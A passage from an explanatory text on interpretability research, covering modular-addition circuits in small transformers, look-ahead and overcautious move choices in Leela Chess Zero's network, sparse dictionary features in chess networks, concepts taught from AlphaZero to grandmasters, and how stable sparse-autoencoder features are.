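The sines and cosines of two angles are enough to find the sine and cosine of their sum. Take the point at angle *x* on a circle of radius 1. Its coordinates are (cos x, sin x), so it equals cos x times the point (1, 0) plus sin x times the point (0, 1). Rotating everything by an angle *y* moves (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). The original point therefore moves to

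cos x · (cos y, sin y) + sin x · (−sin y, cos y)

This point is at angle x + y, so its coordinates must also be cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). That gives two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = wa and y = wb, they give the position of the sum on the circle. The network then scores each possible answer *c* with a third identity of the same kind:

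cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle returns to the start.

On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give

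cosine of the sum: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine of the sum: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is the position of 3.

The answer 3 gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.866, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle with *k* = 5 puts 2 and 4 far from 3 and gives them −0.866. Adding the two scores gives 3 a total of 2, while the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, get a total of 1. Nanda's network used five frequencies.

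### How the team confirmed the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the circles in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the network's representation of the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of these. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations.

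Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the team replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss (its measure of error) rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

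This is better evidence than the maps that seemed to show a carry in Llama, because Nanda's team fitted the formulas to the neurons' activations rather than to the desired outputs.

Knowing the procedure also let the team follow its development. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes. The team measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own and saw the rotation method improve over the next 8,000 passes. The network's accuracy on new pairs rose only after that, so accuracy alone would have made the learning look sudden.

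### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the Clock. It requires multiplying sines and cosines of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. To see what a network would learn if attention couldn't do this multiplication, they trained networks with a modulus of 59 and held the attention constant in some of them.

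These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. On the clock face, the average of 10 and 5 is the point (−0.18, −0.18), and the average of 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68). Both pairs add up to 3, and both averages are on the same diagonal line through the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 3 also has its average on this line, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to find which line is closest to the average. The areas closest to each line look like slices, so the team named the procedure the Pizza.

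The line points at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double the angle. An approximate identity does this without multiplication:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

A network can easily compute absolute values with two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. One outputs positive inputs unchanged, and the other outputs negative inputs with the sign reversed.

The two procedures give an answer *c* these scores:

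Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. It is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5, so the right answer stands out less in the Pizza's output when the numbers are far apart. The Pizza fails when the numbers are directly opposite each other. The pairs 10 and 4 and 11 and 5 both average to the exact centre, although the first adds up to 2 and the second to 4. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers remain difficult. The networks make up for this by using several circles. A Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left, and 91.4% with three.

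The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores when the team isolated a circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The team then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza procedure and those with strong attention learned the Clock procedure, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock procedure.

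Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, as did only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others may have had slightly imperfect circles, but some arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the team left these mostly unexplained. So even for a task this simple, the well-understood procedures may describe only a minority of the networks that solve it.

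### Whether the two are really one procedure

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets a programmer split a calculation modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 10 + 5 leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

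A prime modulus can't be factored into smaller numbers, so this exact split is impossible. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a group of numbers close together on its circle. The circles order the numbers differently, so the groups differ, and only the right answer gets strong support from all the groups.

They also calculated how many circles this takes. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for a modulus *n*. The right answer gets a score of *m*. With a probability of at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

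m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead of one tenth (δ = 0.1) when the modulus is 113, and eight are enough when it is 10,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), concluding that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's team had trained, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc of averages that defines the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The exception was a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead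 of mixing them first. It keeps the two circles separate, but adding their coordinates gives the same disc.

This doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the two numbers strongly affects the right answer's score in their Pizza network but only weakly in their Clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compared what enters the first layer of neurons, so the two networks could start from the same disc and still process it somewhat differently. Nanda's evidence that the neurons' outputs contain the cosine and sine of the sum fits either account.

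Whether two networks follow "the same procedure" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken's team compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. A loose description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, the Pizza formula predicts which pairs will be difficult for a network, but "combine several circles" does not.

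In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive an even more specific prediction for a network with no attention. They trained 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and the random starting weights largely determined which one. A single neuron is unreliable because its score mixes the right signal with errors that depend on its position on the circle. Most of these errors cancel when many neurons are spread evenly around each circle.

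For an idealised version of this network, they proved that the score of an answer *j* to x + y is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·[j = 2x] + (p/4)·[j = 2y]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo *p*, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, gets 10.5. The doubles of the inputs, 6 and 16, get 4.75 each, and every other number gets −1. A programmer looking at the line `(a + b) % p` would have no reason to expect 6 and 16 to rank above the other wrong answers.

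*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on modular multiplication also adds on circles. Earlier studies had found every frequency in such networks, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. The paper traces most of these frequencies to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. So 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, most of the frequencies disappear and the addition on circles becomes visible.

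This is another case, like "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT, where a procedure can look disordered until someone finds the right variables. The arithmetic procedures are short enough to write down and check by hand, but researchers found them by studying trained networks rather than by asking how a programmer would solve the task.

### How language models add ordinary numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in three mid-sized language models, even though such models do not learn arithmetic from a complete table of sums and ordinary addition does not wrap around. They report that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that circles as it rises. The height can track a number's size, while the position on a circle can track something that repeats, such as the last digit. They argue that the models add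 two numbers by using the Clock procedure to combine their helices. Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction and also matters for multiplication and division.

According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks can solve arithmetic with collections of partial rules instead of a general method. For 27 + 64, one rule might favour answers near 90 because the inputs are near 30 and 60. Another might favour answers ending in 1 because the inputs end in 7 and 4. Neither rule gives the answer by itself, but together they favour 91.

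The two views may be less opposed than they seem. In the network that He and colleagues studied, each neuron alone is a poor rule, but together the neurons compute modular addition exactly. A neuron that favours answers ending in 1 could be an isolated rule or part of a circular representation of last digits. Researchers can test which by checking whether a single formula fitted to the neurons' activity on some numbers predicts their activity on others. They can also look at where the network makes mistakes, because a general method should work about equally well across the range of numbers it covers, while separately learned rules would probably leave gaps.

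Neither account describes the column addition that children learn. This fits the experiment on Llama in which removing the apparent carry hardly affected the model's accuracy.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

Like Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero searches when it plays, but Jenner and colleagues studied only its network. The network receives one position and outputs move probabilities after a single pass through 15 layers. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

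Probes had suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. Jenner's team tested whether Leela looks further ahead, using interventions as well as probes. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller network could solve, because simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve those. They also removed the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, because they would not have known which future moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

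In one chess position, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about the rook's later move to h4 should affect its choice.

For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect in log odds:

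log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move ends, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

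The order in which squares mattered also fits look-ahead. The square that the researchers had changed mattered most in the early layers, the destination of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the last layers.

The team found that this information likely travels through one attention head in layer 12, which often carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting the single weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

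Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. Of the network's 360 heads, the team identified 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped these heads from passing on information from the destination of the third move. Blocking the heads for the right kind of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

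A probe given the destination of the first move predicted the destination of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

The experiments do not fully exclude the possibility that the network has memorised tactical patterns that last several moves, and that the third move is part of such a pattern. However, the piece-specific heads are hard to explain by memorisation alone, because they suggest that the network uses the rules of movement to work out what would happen after a move it has not yet played.

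The results also apply mainly to one kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply ends on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. The squares of the opponent's reply also mattered less than expected, and the researchers do not know why.

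Jenner's team mainly found look-ahead along one line of play in Leela's network. A classical engine compares many lines and chooses the best. The team did not test whether the network does this, so they avoid calling its procedure a search.

Like Leela, networks trained to play Sokoban show signs of look-ahead. In this game, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. Jenner and colleagues cite two studies, by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues, that found look-ahead in these networks with linear probes. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they repeatedly update the same set of activations, which is closer to a programmer's loop than Leela's single pass is.

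### Correct moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network often finds the right move through look-ahead but plays a different one, which makes the look-ahead less useful. To see which move each layer favoured, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and let the output stage choose. Play improved with depth, from 1,082 Elo points after layer 10 to 1,670 just before the last layer and 2,268 for the whole network. But in some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the complete network chose another.

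They call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97.0%, the network's separate estimate of the result gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

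The look-ahead seemed to work normally. When Sandmann's team repeated the earlier experiments, the destination of the third move was again unusually important, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, but the correct move also had a lower probability before them. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, and the final step, which processes each square separately, then replaced it.

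To find out what the later layers prefer, the team used the handwritten terms of Stockfish 8. For a term *c* such as king safety, they calculated how much it would change on average if a layer chose the move:

preference = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move *m*. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of −25. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, the preference rises to 0.

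Across many positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This measures which moves the layers favour and doesn't show whether the network contains Stockfish's terms.

The team then steered the network against this preference. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a direction in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding this direction near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions were much less effective.

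This supports the idea that a preference for safety displaces the solutions, but part of the gain may arise because puzzles often reward sacrifices, so almost anything that makes the network more aggressive should help. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Sandmann's team do not know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

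The team ruled out the explanation that the network was only doing what it was trained to do. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solution. The team suggest that the network learned to be cautious, which is usually sensible, and was cautious in positions where it shouldn't have been. On puzzles that the network solves, however, the last layer helps the full engine find the winning move with less search.

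Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to play the winning sacrifices. But its moves also depend on how later layers weight the look-ahead's result relative to other factors, so an accurate account of one procedure may still lead to a wrong prediction of what the network does.

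## Features found without a list of human concepts

A probe looks for a concept that researchers have already chosen, such as king safety, so it can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. With a sparse dictionary, training first finds features in the activations, and researchers then try to work out what each one means.

### How a sparse dictionary works

The simplest kind of sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which Poupart (2024) describes in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. Its encoder turns a list of activations *h* into feature strengths *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

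f = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is a direction that belongs to one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

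The first section's example of five arrows, 72 degrees apart in a layer of two neurons, shows why this penalty matters. The decoder can rebuild the activations (1, 0) exactly from the first feature at a strength of 1, or from its two neighbouring features at a strength of 1.62 each, because the sideways parts of the neighbours' arrows cancel. The penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

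The penalty also makes the dictionary underestimate how strong features are. With λ = 0.1, the loss in this example is lowest when the first feature has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. A different rule, TopK, avoids this by keeping the *K* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Like an autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input. Its features therefore describe part of a calculation, while an autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point.

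Neither method uses labels, but researchers still choose the number of features, the sparsity rule and the training data, and these choices affect which features they find.

### Features in Leela's network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the steps in Leela's network that process each square separately, and a similar kind of dictionary for the attention steps. The training data was 12.5 million positions from Lichess games, or 800 million squares.

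Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, then scored features and single neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. For consistency, meaning how alike the cases that activate a feature or neuron are, transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. This difference fits the hypothesis that superposition mixes several meanings in each neuron and the dictionary separates them.

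The players also scored complexity, and the transcoder features averaged only 2.25. Many of them were probably simple, and simple features tend to be consistent. A dictionary for an untrained network would be a useful comparison.

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules in code for 21 features and compared each rule with the squares on which the feature was active. As Simon and Zou did for proteins, they measured precision and recall, here counted in squares. The table shows six of the 21 features.

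| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square that an enemy rook guards along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

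Low recall means that the human rule is broader than the feature. Suppose a feature is active only on squares that have the king's colour and are next to a pinned piece. The rule "squares of the king's colour" would then have perfect precision and very low recall. It is true of every square where the feature is active, but it omits the pinned piece, which the feature also requires.

A person who used this rule to predict the real feature in the fourth row would be wrong about 91% of the squares that fit the rule, so the feature is not yet human-legible. The feature's precision is also less impressive than it looks, because half the squares on the board are the king's colour.

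Lin and colleagues think low recall often comes from feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one human concept among several narrower features. They attribute part of the low precision to their strict test, which counts weak activity on an irrelevant square as an error. But precision was only about 65 to 75% for several tactical features, even though they ignored activity below a tenth of a feature's maximum.

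The 21 features come from dictionaries with more than 16,000 features each, and the team chose these 21 because they were interpretable. The table therefore shows that Leela's network has some features close to human concepts, but not how common such features are.

### Changing Leela's features

The team tested some of these features in a position where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, while a pawn capture on g7 got 35.8%.

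Black's rook does not guard h7, and the feature for squares guarded by a rook was not active there. When the team copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. So the network uses this feature as its name suggests.

The team also removed the feature for "own pawn" on g2, where White has a pawn that plays no part in the mate. Surprisingly, this raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect.

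Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalued the pawn's defense of White's queen on h3. Without the pawn, the queen seems to be in danger, so the network favors moving it. This can't be the full explanation, because another queen move, a capture on d7, fell from 26.1% to 0.3% at the same time. However, the finding resembles the misplaced caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in the same family of networks.

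The dictionaries also add to the evidence on look-ahead, which had mainly concerned one line of play. For each of the network's top two moves, the team listed the 100 features that most influenced it. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, compared with 0.17% for random lists. In positions where the network rated one move much higher, the overlap was 1.6%. The network therefore seems to assess different moves partly in parallel, with largely separate features, though this doesn't show that it compares whole lines of play as a classical engine does.

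### An unselected sample from Maia-3

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate of how many features people can name. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two layers of Maia-3 and described the first 20 features from each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so these are much like a random sample.

The paper gives the team's assessment of 38 of the 40 features. The team described 31 of them in chess terms, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or a square from which a knight can give check. It called one feature only partly interpretable and six not interpretable. If the 38 are a fair sample, the share of features with a chess description is probably between two thirds and nine tenths.

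This share may be too high for the network as a whole, because the team chose two layers that had looked especially interpretable in early tests. The team also wrote the descriptions itself from only the positions that activated each feature most strongly. As with InceptionV1's curve detectors, weaker activations may not fit the description. Maia-3 learned from human games, which makes it more likely to have learned human concepts.

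Some descriptions are also imprecise, which a count of them does not show. One feature responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", which are unrelated. Two others in the same layer have almost the same description, a square that both sides' pawns control. If they are different features, at least one of the descriptions is incomplete.

### Steering Maia-2 with its own features

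Jiao and colleagues, who had improved Maia-2's play at low ratings by retraining its final layer, also tried to improve it with dictionary features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. Then, for each of their coded chess concepts, they amplified the most closely associated features while the network chose a move.

Amplifying the chosen features raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7% when the rating was set below 1200. Amplifying random features in the same way raised it only to 16.3%. At the settings where Maia-2 normally went wrong, it failed to deal with the relevant concept, such as a threatened piece, in 93.7% of cases. Amplifying the chosen features lowered this to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features.

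Training without labels can therefore find features that affect moves as their associated concepts suggest. Jiao and colleagues still needed a list of human concepts to know which features to amplify. Their method also recovered much less than retraining the final layer had, which suggests the chosen features captured only part of the useful information.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

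AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so its network may contain concepts that no player has. A researcher who found one in a dictionary of learned features would probably mark it as not interpretable. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such concepts and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They began by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rejects. If a concept explains this preference, some direction in the activations should give a higher reading along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. The team looked for the direction *v* with the smallest total weight ‖v‖₁ for which

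v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every depth *t*

Here *zₜ⁺* is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *zₜ⁻* is the list for a rejected line. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better only than its close neighbours.

Suppose a layer has two activations. After one move, they are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 1) and (1, 2). A direction of all zeros satisfies the condition trivially, so we also require a gap of at least 1 between the readings. The direction with the smallest total weight is then (0.5, 0). Its readings are 1.5 and 0.5 after one move, and 2 and 0.5 after two. It gives no weight to the second activation, which doesn't help to separate the lines.

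The method compares each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different depths. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The team first tried the method on known concepts. The condition held in 99% of new examples for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. Amplifying the direction for a strategic theme helped AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on that theme, so the method can find directions that the network uses.

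Poupart trained sparse dictionaries on pairs of similar lines from Leela, separating the features that both lines share from those that differ. A probe that used all the features barely distinguished preferred lines from rejected ones, with an F1 score of 0.578, compared with 0.5 for random guessing on equal numbers of each. He found features that seemed to concern piece safety and rook threats, but he picked these examples by hand.

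### Filters for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they used only positions in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. Their search produced many directions, some of which represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position. Two filters removed most of the directions.

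The first stage tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each concept, the team collected positions that exemplify it, called prototypes. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained the pupil to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained another pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less on the prototypes. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

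The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. For each set, they calculated the directions along which the activations varied most and tried to rebuild the concept's direction from them. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately than the same number from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

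The novelty filter compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, so a concept can pass it without being new to people. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely reach a position where it matters.

### The grandmaster study

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each spent two hours working on puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same positions, and then two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. The study reports the results without names. The percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

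| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Five of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first player. Without that player, the total rose from 13 to 19 out of 40, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

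Schut and colleagues describe no control for the effect of practice on the grandmasters' scores. A second group of grandmasters could have spent the hour on unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the second test, a comparison the study did make for the student networks. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the team acknowledges that difficulty varied.

The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style of play instead of a particular concept. AlphaZero often prioritizes space and active pieces over material, and it switches between the two sides of the board more readily than people do. A grandmaster who noticed this could do better on many puzzles without learning the concept behind any of them. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for the earlier work with McGrath and colleagues.

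An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments did not show faulty reasoning. But AlphaZero's move was not always the only good one. In one drawn endgame, several other moves were just as good, and the team calls this puzzle a shortcoming of its selection method. In another, AlphaZero chose a move that forced a draw, but the grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes. In such cases, the score measures imitation of AlphaZero more than understanding. The score can also understate learning, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test but chose another.

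The players' comments show more clearly what was new. In AlphaZero's solution to one puzzle, White's bishop attacks a knight, Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, which allows White to sacrifice its queen later. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

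The team notes that provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea and suggests that the new element is combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice. More generally, they think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it considers relevant in a position. If so, these concepts may be new combinations of familiar ones rather than something outside human experience.

The team also mapped how the new concepts connect to known ones. This concept's strongest links were to space and to recapturing pieces. The map is hard to interpret because it contains 29% of all possible connections, so most concepts are linked to many others.

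### Learning from engines without looking inside them

Players can also learn from an engine by studying its moves. In October 2026, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues published *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, a study of professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. To calculate it, they placed extra stones at random, used the engine KataGo to estimate how each one changed control of the board, and recorded which groups and areas were affected together.

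Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled at a higher level than before the rise. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a top professional in 2016, so it may have strengthened the trend but can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues note that stronger Go programs of an older kind had appeared shortly before the rise began. The study is observational, so other changes in training or competition could have contributed.

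They also cite earlier studies that link the use of AI in board games to better and more novel moves, but also to a narrower range of patterns. These studies show more broadly than a test of four grandmasters can that people's play changes after they encounter strong engines, but they don't show that players acquired any concept from inside a network. No one has tested whether puzzles chosen using a network's activations teach more than ordinary study of its games.

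### Different dictionaries from the same network

If a dictionary recovers the features a network really has, training it again should give much the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and often got different features. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds.

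Researchers compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict test based on the work of Paulo and Belrose. The test pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings match it to the same feature and both cosines are above 0.7, which means angles of less than about 46 degrees.

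In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature from one dictionary had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none.

The 30% and 75% figures measure different things, so the increase doesn't mean that the problem has mostly gone away. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a much smaller model with a smaller dictionary, and they compared only decoder directions.

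Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which the features found varied with the size of the dictionary, meaning the number of features it contains. A larger dictionary may split a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. Low recall for a rule such as "squares guarded by a rook" may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary size as well as how the network works.

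### What the unstable features do

Unstable features, the ones that fail to reappear, seem to matter less. In GPT-2, they were active 0.18% of the time on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still harmed the network's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

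The individual features change from one dictionary to the next, but they cover largely the same space. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. One dictionary might describe them with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point, so neither is more correct. But the closest arrows in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one has a match in the other.

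More training data helps, but it can't settle such a choice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2. It matched the features of dictionaries trained on less data against those of one trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of features strictly matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. But the dictionary trained on the least data rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the one trained on the most, so a dictionary can perform well on standard tests before its features have stabilized.

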